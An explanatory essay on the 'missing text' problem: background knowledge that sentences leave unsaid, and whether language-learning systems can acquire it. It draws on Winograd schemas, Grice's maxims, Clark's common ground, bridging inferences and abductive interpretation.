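# Unstated background knowledge as a limit on learning the meaning of language from text

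## What do sentences leave unsaid, and why might that matter to a system that learns from text?

Speakers and writers leave out most of what they expect their audience to know. In "Sam and Bill wanted to take the girls to the movies ..." readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill, and few notice that they have made a choice, although the grammar also allows the girls. Terry Winograd (1973) used this example in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* to show that readers draw on the unstated knowledge that whoever does the inviting pays for the tickets. Readers also supply, without being told, that cinemas charge for admission and that the outing probably fell through.

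The computer scientist Walid Saba (2018), in *On the Winograd Schema*, called what sentences leave unsaid "missing text" and its pervasiveness the "missing text phenomenon." He argued that it prevents a machine from coming to understand language by training on text alone, which is roughly how developers build the systems behind today's chat assistants. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The question didn't state that the car has to get there too, and all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested ten models on a hundred scenarios with unstated conditions of this sort. Four of the models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time, but the same models sometimes acted on a condition after the researchers had removed it.

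### Kinds of missing text

Saba takes examples from several areas of linguistics. In the simplest, the sentence leaves out a verb. A reader of "John enjoyed the book" understands that John enjoyed reading it. He could have enjoyed writing or selling it, but reading is what people mostly do with books. Likewise, if John enjoyed a cigarette, the reader understands that he enjoyed smoking it.

In metonymy, a speaker names one thing to refer to another connected with it. A waiter who says "The omelet wants another beer" means the person eating the omelet.

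Other sentences leave open how their parts fit together. In "I read a story about evolution in the last ten minutes", the final phrase gives the time of the reading. In "I read a story about evolution in the last ten million years", it gives the time of the evolution. The grammar is the same in both, so only someone who knows roughly how long reading and evolution take can tell what the phrase modifies. Linguists call this the problem of prepositional phrase attachment. Words such as "a" and "every" cause a similar difficulty, known as quantifier scope. Interpreting them in order would make "John visited a house on every street" describe a single house that stands on all the streets. Readers instead understand that John visited a different house on each street.

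A pronoun can also refer to something the sentence never names. In Saba's example, Dave announces at school that he hopes to become a guitarist, "because he thinks it is a great instrument". Readers infer that "it" means the guitar because they know that guitarists play guitars and that guitars are instruments.

Linguists had mostly studied and explained these constructions separately. Saba (2018), in *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge*, found this surprising, and added metaphors ("Simon is a rock") and compounds (a "brick house" is a house made of brick) to what he regards as one phenomenon. The grouping is useful, but it combines two rather different things: words the speaker could have said but didn't, such as "reading" or "the person eating", and the knowledge a hearer uses to work out which words are missing. A waiter who leaves out "the person eating" when in a hurry might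 say it on a quiet day, but even then wouldn't add that omelets don't drink.

### What a system learns from text

A corpus is the body of text from which a system learns, such as one newspaper's archive or a large part of the public web. Co-occurrence statistics are counts or probabilities of which words or sentences appear together in a corpus. Their use is based on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, Saba (2023) traces this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris and to a saying attributed to J. R. Firth, that you know a word by its company.

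A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, usually by predicting each word from the ones before it. Using patterns it has fitted to a corpus, it can assign a probability even to a sentence that nobody has ever written, which would have a count of zero.

Reference resolution means working out what a pronoun or other expression stands for. The antecedent is the earlier expression that introduces that thing. In "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", an example from Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, "he" has only one possible antecedent. Saba sorts harder cases by how much a reader needs to know beyond the words themselves. In "John informed Mary that he passed the exam", the reader can use gender to find the antecedent. If some graduate students published twenty papers and "few of them" appeared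 in top journals, the reader needs to know that papers are what appear in journals. Other sentences require more knowledge because either candidate is possible and one is only more plausible, given how the world usually works. In a few sentences, such as "Jon told Bill that he wasn't selected by the committee", nobody can identify the antecedent without hearing more of the conversation.

### The box in the pen and the councilmen

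Researchers ran into this problem when they first tried to make computers translate. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where Little John finally found the toy box he had been looking for. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose one. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know the rough sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

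In 1949, Warren Weaver circulated a proposal that a machine could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they already know how big things are, but that a machine could process the whole book and still lack that knowledge.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He thought that this amounted to supplying a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious scheme for making a machine do the same. He concluded that machine translation would continue to need a human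 editor. He did not consider whether a machine might learn the facts by reading.

Winograd made a similar point with a pronoun, in an example best known from his 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language* but already present in the MIT report behind it, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971). City councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or, in a second version, "because they advocated revolution". English uses "they" for either group, but French has a masculine form and a feminine one, so a program translating into French has to work out which group is meant. To do that, it needs to know something about city councilmen as well as having a grammar and a dictionary. Winograd's remedy was to write the knowledge into the program by hand, which he could manage only for a very small world, a table of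 toy blocks and a simulated robot that moved them.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, turned the councilmen sentence into a pattern for a test. They wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation and can get a long way by joking and changing the subject. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences differing in a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Their standard example is this:

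*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Each schema mentions two parties, and the pronoun must agree with both in gender and number, so a reader can't use grammar to choose between them. In this one, the reader has to know that when one thing doesn't fit inside another, either the thing is too big or the container is too small.

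The swapped word guards against shortcuts. A program that always chose the first noun would get one version right and the other wrong. Levesque and colleagues reasoned that the same would happen to a program that relied on word statistics, since words like "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts. They wanted every question to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a corpus would reliably give the answer. In their example of a question that fails this requirement, some women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or, in the other version, "carcinogenic". A program can ignore the sentence and answer correctly just by finding that "pregnant" occurs more often near "women" than near "pills".

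Amsili and Seminck (2017), in *A Google-Proof Collection of French Winograd Schemas*, put a number on this. For each question they measured how strongly each candidate answer is associated with the word that changes, using a quantity called mutual information:

MI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(x) · P(y) is the probability expected by chance. A score of zero means no association, and each extra point means that the pair occurs twice as often relative to chance. In one of the schemas, a sculpture falls off a shelf because it was too "cluttered" or too "heavy". In a corpus of 1.6 billion words of French web text, the French for "clutter" scored 10.01 with "shelf", about a thousand times the chance rate, and 4.23 with "sculpture", about nineteen times the chance rate. The higher score matches the right answer, since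 "it" refers to the shelf when the word is "cluttered".

So corpus counts reveal the answer to this schema, but they hardly help across the collection as a whole. Amsili and Seminck could apply the method to 180 questions, and the corpus held usable counts for 131 of them. On those, choosing the candidate with the higher score was right 55 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

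That result covers only simple counts, and Amsili and Seminck claimed no more. They were unsure whether word2vec, which turns co-occurrence patterns into lists of numbers representing words, should count as "obvious" statistics. Levesque and colleagues expected success to come from programs that store knowledge explicitly and reason with it, but if statistics over large corpora turned out to work better, they wrote, "so be it". Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, turns their "Google-proof" rule for choosing test questions into a limit on what any corpus can teach. On his account, a question is Google-proof because a system that has processed a large corpus cannot learn the answer from correlations in it.

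### Unstated in the sentence, unstated in the corpus

Saba's most accessible statement of his view is *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, published in The Gradient in 2021. He argues that speakers leave out whatever they can safely assume their hearers know, and that understanding them means recovering what they left out. In his view, a system that learns only from text has no access to the knowledge this requires, because people don't put that knowledge into text.

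The first claim is widely accepted by people who study language, and Saba links it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as required and no more. The problem is in the third claim, where "left out" can mean two things. A fact may be unstated in the sentence, meaning the speaker omits it from one utterance, though other people may have written it down elsewhere. Or it may be unstated in the corpus, meaning hardly anyone has written it anywhere in the text the system learns from.

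Saba's examples show beyond doubt that sentences omit background knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence that the corpus omits it. Dave's sentence doesn't mention that guitarists play guitars, but any dictionary does. The trophy sentence contains no general rule about containers, yet people often write that something was too big to go into a bag or through a door. Bar-Hillel's playpen is a harder case, because few writers can have had reason to write that a playpen is larger than a toy box, although a shop's catalog may give the measurements of both. It would also be hard to find anyone who has written that omelets don't drink beer.

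If a speaker leaves something out because everybody knows it, every other speaker has the same reason to leave it out, so it may be missing from a whole corpus as well as from a single sentence. Saba thinks that people all tend to leave out the same things. But a large corpus also contains a good deal of writing for readers who don't yet have this common knowledge, such as children's books, textbooks and assembly instructions.

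The literature moves between claims about what a single sentence leaves out and claims about what all text leaves out. Levesque and colleagues wrote of background knowledge that is "not expressed in the words of the sentence", which is a claim only about that sentence. Saba quotes this with approval and then describes missing text as "never explicitly stated", which, read literally, is a claim about everything anyone has written. In a footnote to his commentary of the same year, he writes "almost never" instead.

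Five years later, he gave up part of the stronger claim. Saba wrote in 2023 that large language models had shown that a system can recover "quite a bit of commonsense knowledge" from everyday language, where it is "clearly encoded". If so, the corpus did contain, in some form, much of what speakers leave out of their sentences. He did not conclude that the models understand what they read, and in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) he continued to test them, using sentences in which an omelet orders a beer.

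## Why do speakers leave out what they share with their listeners?

Saba tied missing text to Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as required "but not more", and put the last three words in bold. Grice's own rule is narrower than this emphasis suggests.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

People in a conversation have some common purpose, even if it is only to pass the time, and they expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called this the cooperative principle. He grouped the more specific rules that follow from it under quantity, quality (be truthful), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). The maxim of quantity is that speakers should make their contribution "as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange, and no more informative than that.

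Grice compared this with two people mending a car. If one of them needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, not two or six.

The maxim limits speakers to the information that the exchange requires, but this does not rule out saying what their hearers already know. In the example of the mechanic, six screws are too many because the repair needs four, whether or not he already has two in his pocket. Someone who says "you're allergic to nuts" to a friend reaching for the walnut cake follows the maxim, although both of them know about the allergy. Answering a question about the time with the history of one's watch breaks it, even if all of that history is new to the hearer.

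Saba's conclusion follows from Grice's maxim only if the purposes of ordinary talk seldom require people to say what their hearers already know. This is often true, but less so of a lesson or a legal contract, where the writer has to spell out much that many readers could have supplied. Grice's rule "Be brief", which he listed under manner, arguably supports Saba's conclusion more directly.

Grice also doubted whether an upper limit on information belonged on his list of maxims. He wrote that one might say telling people too much merely wastes their time and doesn't breach the cooperative principle. He suggested in reply that surplus information can raise side issues, and that hearers may wrongly suppose the speaker had some point in providing it. But the maxim of relevance might already rule out such information.

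An example he used for another purpose shows how strong that supposition can be. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". People don't normally mention this about bank employees, so the listener starts to wonder what is wrong with the friend, or with his colleagues. A speaker who states what usually goes without saying can convey something quite different, and avoiding this is a better reason to leave it out than saving effort.

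Grice was writing about talk, whereas a corpus is mostly writing. He was once attracted to the idea that the cooperative principle works like a contract between people engaged in a joint task, but he found that this idea fit quarrels and letter writing badly. He hoped to show instead that anyone who wants to inform or influence others has reason to follow the maxims, though he wasn't sure he could.

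### Saving effort

Other writers have explained the upper limit by the effort of speaking and listening. In 1949 the linguist George Zipf imagined a speaker who cared only about his own effort and so used a single word for everything. His listeners would prefer a separate word for each meaning, so that they never had to guess. Zipf thought that languages settle somewhere between the two. He predicted that the number of meanings a word has would grow with the square root of its frequency, and found that it roughly does.

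Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, accept Zipf's basic intuition but repeat an objection to his version of it, that a speaker who said only "ba" would save no effort because he would have to keep explaining what he meant. They replace Zipf's conflict between speaker and hearer with one between clarity and ease, which affects both. Pilots say "Bravo" and "Charlie" for B and C because the longer names are clearer over a bad radio link, though they take longer to say. Saba's account, in The Gradient, is closer to Zipf's. He suggests that over about 200,000 years people arrived at a balance in which the speaker encodes the minimum and leaves out whatever he can safely assume the listener already knows.

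The linguist Laurence Horn replaced Grice's maxims with two opposed principles. The encyclopedia entry *Q-principle* gives them as "Say as much as you can (given R)" and "Say no more than you must (given Q)", where Q stands for quantity and R for relation. Because of Q, a hearer who learns that a man "entered a house" infers that it wasn't his own, since otherwise the speaker would have said so. R leads speakers to say less. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, object that theories of this kind generally don't specify what happens when the principles conflict, so they can't predict how hearers will interpret an utterance. The theories also lead us to expect that speakers will leave things out, but they don't predict how much or which things.

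Stephen Levinson gave a reason for speakers to say less: "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* (Levinson, 2024) argues that people encode speech slowly but comprehend it fast. Speakers manage at most seven or eight syllables a second, while listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech at three times its original speed. Listeners therefore have spare capacity to work out what the speaker left unsaid. Writers are under less of this pressure when they have time to revise.

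Piantadosi and colleagues turned the general idea into a proof. They measure a hearer's uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the average number of bits of information it takes to settle which meaning the speaker intends:

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

P(m) is the probability of a meaning m, and the sum runs over all the possible meanings. If the hearer also knows the context, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy within each context c, averaged over contexts:

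H[M|C] = −Σ P(c) Σ P(m|c) log₂ P(m|c)

Whenever context carries any information about meaning, H[M|C] is smaller than H[M]. Suppose "run" means a score in baseball half the time and a tear in a stocking the other half. A hearer with no context needs one more bit of information to determine the meaning. Suppose also that half of these conversations are about sport, where the baseball meaning is 95 percent likely, and half are about clothes, where the stocking meaning is 95 percent likely. A hearer who knows the topic needs only about 0.29 more bits on average.

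An efficient language conveys only what the context doesn't supply. A theorem of Claude Shannon's implies that someone who lacks the context can't reliably work out the meaning from this smaller amount of information, so the sentences will look ambiguous to them.

This is the most exact statement of the view that speakers leave out what hearers can supply. Piantadosi and colleagues count knowledge of the world as part of the context, so their proof covers the omissions that interest Saba. But they also count neighboring words, such as those that show "run" is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "we run", and anyone who has the text has those words too. The proof shows that a sentence in isolation won't contain everything a reader needs to interpret it, but not how much of the rest appears elsewhere in the text. It also assumes that speaker and hearer have similar expectations about language and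 the world, which is more likely for two colleagues than for an author and a stranger.

The statistical evidence from Piantadosi and colleagues is about words. If languages save effort by reusing their easiest words, short and common words should have the most meanings. The researchers found this pattern in English, German and Dutch, both before and after accounting for the tendency of short words to be common. When they counted words that sound alike, forms built from familiar sound sequences also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but not in English. These results are good reasons to think that vocabularies are economical, but the researchers did not measure how often people leave out facts that their listeners know.

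Grice listed "Avoid ambiguity" among his rules of manner. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, points out that people break this rule all the time for no apparent communicative purpose, as one would expect if context usually resolves the ambiguity. Noam Chomsky cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication, and Piantadosi and colleagues presented their proof as a reply to him. Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, thinks they misunderstood Chomsky, who was talking about a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. The missing text argument can hold whichever side is right, since people may efficiently use a capacity that evolved for something else.

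### Common ground

A speaker who wants to be brief has to judge what the hearer can supply. Common ground is what each person in a conversation assumes the others accept, and assumes that the others make the same assumption about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the term its technical sense in 1978. Clark and Marshall (1981) report in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* that he defined presuppositions as what the speaker takes to be the common ground, or treats as common or mutual knowledge.

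On Stalnaker's account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, which can be pictured as the set of possible ways the world might be that fit what everyone has accepted so far. A person who says "the shop is shut" proposes ruling out every possibility in which it is open. If nobody objects, they can all then take the closure for granted. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) likewise describe common ground as growing while people talk.

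Common ground can also grow without anyone asserting the new information. A woman who says "I have to pick up my sister" presupposes that she has a sister, and a hearer who didn't know this will usually just accept it. Philosophers call this accommodation. Clark and Marshall give similar cases without using the term. If Ann says "Please pass the salt" when Bob hasn't noticed any, he will assume there is some and look for it. She can also tell him that the fourth root of 81 is the number of sisters she has. Bob doesn't need to know beforehand that the root is 3, as long as he can work it out.

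Speakers also leave unsaid some things that their hearers don't yet know. Saba's formula, that we don't say what we can assume we all know, doesn't cover these cases. It would be more accurate to say that we leave out what we expect the hearer can infer.

### Knowing what the other person knows

Shared knowledge is hard to define. Clark and Marshall illustrate this with a cinema, the Roxy, that shows a different Marx Brothers film each night. In the morning, Ann and Bob read together in the early edition of the newspaper that tonight's film is *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", meaning *Monkey Business*.

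Suppose Ann sees the correction and has no reason to think Bob has. She knows which film is on, but Bob will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*. So Bob has to know about the correction too.

Suppose instead that Bob finds the correction and circles it in red, and Ann later sees his circle. Both of them now know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob will still take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because he doesn't know that she has seen the late edition.

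In another version, Ann marks the correction herself and then watches, unnoticed, as Bob finds it. He now knows that she knows about the correction, but because he doesn't realize that she saw him reading, he will reason that she still expects him to think of *A Day at the Races*. He also has to know that she knows that he knows about the correction. Clark and Marshall add another version involving a mirror and show that one could keep constructing such cases forever.

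The philosopher Stephen Schiffer defined mutual knowledge as follows. Two people, A and B, mutually know that *p* if A knows that *p*, B knows that *p*, A knows that B knows that *p*, B knows that A knows that *p*, and so on without end. David Lewis had already used the same idea, which he called common knowledge, to explain conventions, including those that make up a language. People cannot be checking every condition on this list before they speak, because that would take forever and they can refer to a film in a few seconds.

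People might check the first three or four conditions and stop there. Clark and Marshall think this happens occasionally but doubt that it is normal. In one study they cite, at most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle cartoons in which one person thinks about what a second person thinks about the first, yet children of six to eight seem to refer to things successfully much of the time. Clark and Marshall also suggest that adults easily lose track of any statement more complex than the fourth condition.

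Their own answer builds on Lewis. People look for a situation that justifies the whole list at once. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Three things are true of this situation:

1. Both have reason to believe that it holds.
2. It indicates to both that the other has reason to believe this too.
3. It indicates to both that there is a candle on the table.

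If each also assumes the other is attentive and rational, every line of Schiffer's list follows, and neither has to work through it. Lewis had described his own hierarchy as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". According to Clark's *Using Language* (1996), most later investigators still took the infinite list to be the only proper definition, and some rejected common ground altogether because of it.

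People can get this kind of evidence by perceiving something together, as with the candle, or from what one of them said earlier in the conversation. They can also get it from belonging to the same community, if everyone in that community knows the fact and assumes that the others do. They often combine these sources. When Ann says that she bought a candle but the wick had broken off, Bob knows about the candle because she mentioned it, and about the wick because everyone knows that candles have wicks.

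Which source a speaker relies on matters a great deal for a system that learns from text. Whatever someone said earlier is in the text, if the corpus contains the whole conversation. What two people could see as they talked may not appear in any text, but it mostly concerns a single occasion, such as where the salt was, and would help little with other sentences. Saba's argument is mainly about the general knowledge that people share as members of a community.

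### Does everyone leave out the same things?

Saba extends his argument from single sentences to the corpus, which works only if people all leave out the same things. In The Gradient, he says they do because everyone shares the same background knowledge.

In Clark's theory, what speakers leave out depends on who is listening. Common ground belongs to sets of people, not to individuals, according to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Clark divides it into two kinds. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have seen, done or talked about together. Strangers have none, and some couples have so much that they develop a private vocabulary. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same cultural community, such as a nationality, a profession or the followers of a sport. Two ophthalmologists can take the anatomy of the eye for granted with each other,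 but with anyone else they can assume only that the person knows what sort of thing ophthalmologists know.

*Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) uses the term "audience design" for the way speakers fit what they say to their hearers. Clark describes an experiment in which a student stopped people in Boston and asked the way to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. People gave him brief directions when he asked in a local accent. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, they mentioned more landmarks and told him how to recognize the store.

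In another study, by Ellen Isaacs and Clark, one person told another how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. The researchers didn't tell the 32 pairs who was a New Yorker, but people revealed it, for instance by naming a building or asking what the picture showed. After two postcards, participants could tell New Yorkers from others 85 percent of the time.

Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, objected that research of this sort often fails to test common ground. A proper experiment would hold constant what two people know and vary only whether that information is common ground between them. The Boston experiment doesn't do this, since an out-of-towner also knows less about Boston. The people giving directions may have guessed what the student knew without considering what he knew about their knowledge. That simpler explanation still counts against Saba's step,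 because either way people tell one listener what they leave out for another.

Speakers also sometimes misjudge what their listeners know. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss asked Columbia University students how likely other students were to recognize fifteen public figures from their pictures. Their estimates tracked actual recognition closely, with a correlation of 0.95. But students who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much more recognizable than did those who couldn't. People tend to overestimate how widely others share their knowledge, so they sometimes leave out things their listeners need.

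A corpus contains text written for different audiences. Clark lists driving on the right and wearing dark clothes to funerals among the things Americans take for granted with one another, and a guidebook for foreign visitors might well mention both. He also treats what usually happens during a restaurant meal as communal knowledge, and notes that it may differ between America and Korea. Much of what Saba's and Winograd's examples leave unsaid is also communal knowledge, including what a waiter means by "the omelet" and who pays when someone invites the girls to the movies. Some people don't know these things, so writers have some reason to write them down.

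Clark's theory gives Saba more support when the knowledge is shared by everyone. Clark thinks that people treat some knowledge as common ground with every other adult in the world, such as that objects are subject to gravity, that animals need food and water, and that people have names and exchange goods. He writes that it is "hard to exaggerate" how many such basic concepts there are. They surely include the knowledge needed to make sense of the trophy and the suitcase, since writers don't need to tell anyone that large things don't fit into small ones. If common knowledge is missing from the whole corpus because everyone has it, the gaps should be among these basic concepts.

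People sometimes write down even what they take for granted. How much Grice's maxim requires a speaker to say depends on the purpose of the exchange, and some exchanges require stating the obvious. A physics textbook may state that objects fall before explaining how fast, and manufacturers put labels on ladders to warn people that they can fall off.

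## How do listeners work out what was not said?

If speakers leave out what they expect hearers to infer, hearers need a way to find the right inference. This is hard because almost any sentence supports many inferences.

### Bridging

Readers of "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm." take the beer to be among the supplies, though the first sentence doesn't mention beer. This is a bridging inference, which links an expression to something the earlier text implied but did not mention.

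Clark and Haviland (1977) explain in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* why hearers infer what was not said. English sentences present some information as already known to the hearer and some as new. In "It was Mary who left", the known information is that somebody left, and the new information is that it was Mary. The hearer searches memory for the known event and attaches the new information to it. This search succeeds at once if the previous sentence was "John saw someone leave the party early". But if it was "In the group there was one person missing", the hearer finds no departure in memory and has to assume that the person is missing because she left.

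Clark's *Bridging* (1975) sorts the inferences that connect one sentence to another by how predictable they are. Someone who reads about a room can expect it to have a ceiling, and probably windows. Hardly anyone thinks of chandeliers until the next sentence says that "the chandeliers sparkled brightly", and then readers accept that the room has some. The writer has told them something new without asserting it, just as a woman who says she has to pick up her sister tells the hearer that she has one. In the same way, "John died yesterday. The murderer got away" tells readers that John was murdered.

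Listeners also have to infer how events are connected. In "John fell. What he did was trip on a rock," the tripping caused the fall. In "John fell. What he did was break his arm," the fall caused the break. The wording is otherwise the same, so listeners have to use what they know about falling to work out which event caused the other.

Clark saw that a hearer could keep adding inferences to a bridge forever. From "Alex went to a party last night. He's going to get drunk again tonight", people infer that Alex gets drunk at parties. They could instead infer that he meets women at parties, that their voices remind him of his mother, and that thinking about her makes him angry enough to drink. Clark proposed that hearers build the shortest plausible bridge, since the speaker must have intended one particular bridge and expected them to find it. Two years later, he and Haviland were less confident.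 When hearers are told that Mavis liked Marvin very much and that "what he did was give her a diamond brooch", they could infer that the gift caused her affection or resulted from it, and neither bridge is obviously shorter. Clark and Haviland guessed that hearers look for the most direct bridge, but had "no firm suggestions" beyond that.

### Measuring the extra step

Readers should need more time if they have to build a bridge. Haviland and Clark tested this in *What's new?* (1974) with 68 short sequences like the one about Horace. Sixteen people read them in a device that displayed one sentence at a time, and pressed a button when they felt they had understood each sentence. In half of the sequences that each person saw, the first sentence introduced the thing that the second sentence referred to ("Horace got some beer out of the car"). In the other half, it mentioned only something like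 picnic supplies. People took 835 milliseconds on average to read the second sentence when they needed no bridge and 1,016 when they did.

But the easier version also repeated the word "beer", which could have made it faster to read. The researchers therefore ran the experiment again with first sentences such as "Horace was especially fond of beer", which contains the word but introduces no particular beer. Readers still took longer after these sentences than after ones that did introduce some beer, 1,168 milliseconds against 1,031. In a third experiment, 27 people read sentences containing words like "again". "This Christmas he got drunk again" took 1,323 milliseconds to read after a sentence stating that Larry got drunk last Christmas, and 1,397 after one stating only that he went to a lot of parties.

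These differences are small compared with the time it takes to speak. "The picnic supplies included some beer" has ten syllables, so even at Levinson's top rate of seven or eight syllables a second, saying it would take well over a second. The reader inferred the same information in less than a fifth of a second.

The reading times show that readers did something extra, but not exactly what they inferred. However, Garnham, Oakhill and Reynolds (2017), in *Anaphoric Islands and Anaphoric Forms*, cite later studies in which readers did not slow down at an unmentioned object. For instance, Simon Garrod and Anthony Sanford found no delay when a text said that someone drove to London and then referred to "the car". Perhaps readers already have a car in mind once they know that someone is driving.

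Listeners seem to trust what a sentence presents as already known. Clark and Haviland describe an experiment in which Peter Hornby read people a sentence and then showed them a picture for a twentieth of a second. People missed 39 percent of mistakes in the new information, as when they heard "It is the boy who is petting the cat" and saw a girl petting a cat. They missed 72 percent of mistakes in the part presented as known, as when they heard "It is the girl who is petting the dog" and saw the same picture.

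### The cheapest explanation

Clark and Haviland give another example, in which there is a full moon again and "this time it was Maxine that Max killed". They thought this would make sense only to a listener who already knew that Max was a werewolf. But many readers will infer that he is a werewolf from the sentences themselves, because that would explain why someone put them together.

Inference to the best explanation is called abduction. In *Interpretation As Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) built a theory of interpretation on it as part of the TACITUS project at the research institute SRI. On their account, interpreting a text means finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. The hearer tries to prove the content of the text from knowledge that both parties already share. Gaps in the proof may be filled with assumptions, but each assumption carries a penalty,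 and the best interpretation is the one with the lowest total. One of their examples is "The Boston office called". Offices can't make telephone calls, so the hearer assumes that a person at the office did, much as a waiter's colleague takes "the omelet" to mean a person.

The costs spread through rules. Suppose that P₁ and P₂ together imply Q, and that each has a weight, w₁ and w₂. A hearer who needs to establish Q can either assume it outright or establish P₁ and P₂ instead, at these prices:

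cost(P₁) = w₁ × cost(Q)  
cost(P₂) = w₂ × cost(Q)

Anything the hearer already accepts is free.

The picnic shows how this works, using invented numbers. "The beer" signals that the hearer should be able to identify some beer, so assuming it outright carries a high penalty, say 10. Under one rule, if there are picnic supplies (weight 0.8) and they are of a kind that includes beer (weight 0.3), then there is beer. Using this rule would carry a penalty of 8 for assuming the supplies and 3 for assuming that they include beer. The total of 11 is worse than assuming the beer outright. But the first sentence has already mentioned picnic supplies, so the 8 drops to zero. Under a second rule, if there is a car (weight 0.8) and someone uses it to deliver beer (weight 0.8), then there is beer. The first sentence also mentions the car.

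| Explanation of "the beer" | What the hearer has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It has no connection with what came before | That there is some beer | 10 |
| It was in the car for delivery | That the car is used to deliver beer | 8 |
| It was among the picnic supplies | That the supplies included beer | 3 |

Of the three explanations, the hearer chooses the one involving the picnic supplies. All three have to assume that the beer is warm, because this is new information, so its warmth doesn't affect the choice.

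The theory treats Clark's classes of bridge as differences in how readily a listener assumes something. Once a room has been mentioned, listeners assume a ceiling almost automatically, windows a little less readily, and chandeliers less readily still. The theory also improves on Clark's rule that listeners choose the shortest bridge, because it lets them choose two likely assumptions over a single unlikely one.

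The approach, however, depends on having the right rules and weights, which people had to write into the program. The theory describes how a hearer uses the knowledge that picnics often involve beer, but not how anyone acquires it. Eugene Charniak and Solomon Shimony showed in 1990 that in a simpler scheme of this type the costs can be negative logarithms of probabilities, which makes the lowest-cost explanation the most probable one. With base-2 logarithms, a cost of 3 means a probability of one in eight. A system might then try to estimate the costs from what people write about picnics.

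### Does the unsaid consist of sentences?

The speaker could have said "The picnic supplies included beer". Saba treats missing text in general as words the speaker could have said, and prints them in square brackets, as in "John enjoyed [reading] the book". Philosophers of language disagree about whether what is left unsaid consists of such words.

Grice limited what a speaker says to the conventional meaning of the words, what the names and pronouns refer to, and the relevant sense of any ambiguous word. Anything else a speaker gets across by relying on the hearer to assume cooperation is an implicature, such as the hint that a man who "hasn't been to prison yet" might end up there. Clark classes bridges as implicatures. If he is right, the missing text about the beer is a separate sentence that the hearer adds, and "The beer was warm" is complete without it.

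Pronouns complicate this division. Grice counts what a pronoun refers to as part of what is said, and implicatures are supposed to depend on what is said. But to work out who "they" are in the sentence about the councilmen, a hearer has to reason about what the speaker is likely to mean, which is the same kind of reasoning that produces implicatures. Levinson calls this circularity "Grice's circle".

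Other philosophers and linguists count much more of the unstated content as part of what is said. Suppose a child has cut his finger and his mother tells him, "You're not going to die." Taken literally, this means that he will live forever. François Recanati argues that neither of them would accept that as a report of what she said, which was that he won't die from the cut. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson call this kind of filled-out content an "explicature", and Robyn Carston has developed the idea at length.

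Their best evidence comes from unsaid material that affects only part of a sentence. "It's better to get married and have children than to have children and get married" makes sense if "and" means "and then". Without the order of events, the sentence compares a thing with itself, so a hearer who had to settle what the whole sentence says before looking for implicatures would begin with a meaningless comparison. Some followers of Grice, including Levinson, accept such cases and hold that hearers can work out implicatures for part of a sentence as they go.

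Saba's brackets suit this view, since they put the missing words inside the sentence. They also suggest that one particular phrase is missing, when often no single phrase is. The mother could have added "from this cut" or "today" or "of something so small", and she need not have had any of these in mind. Carston doubts that any sentence, however long, fully spells out the thought behind it. If Carston is right, the words in the brackets paraphrase what the hearer understood, and several other paraphrases would work equally well.

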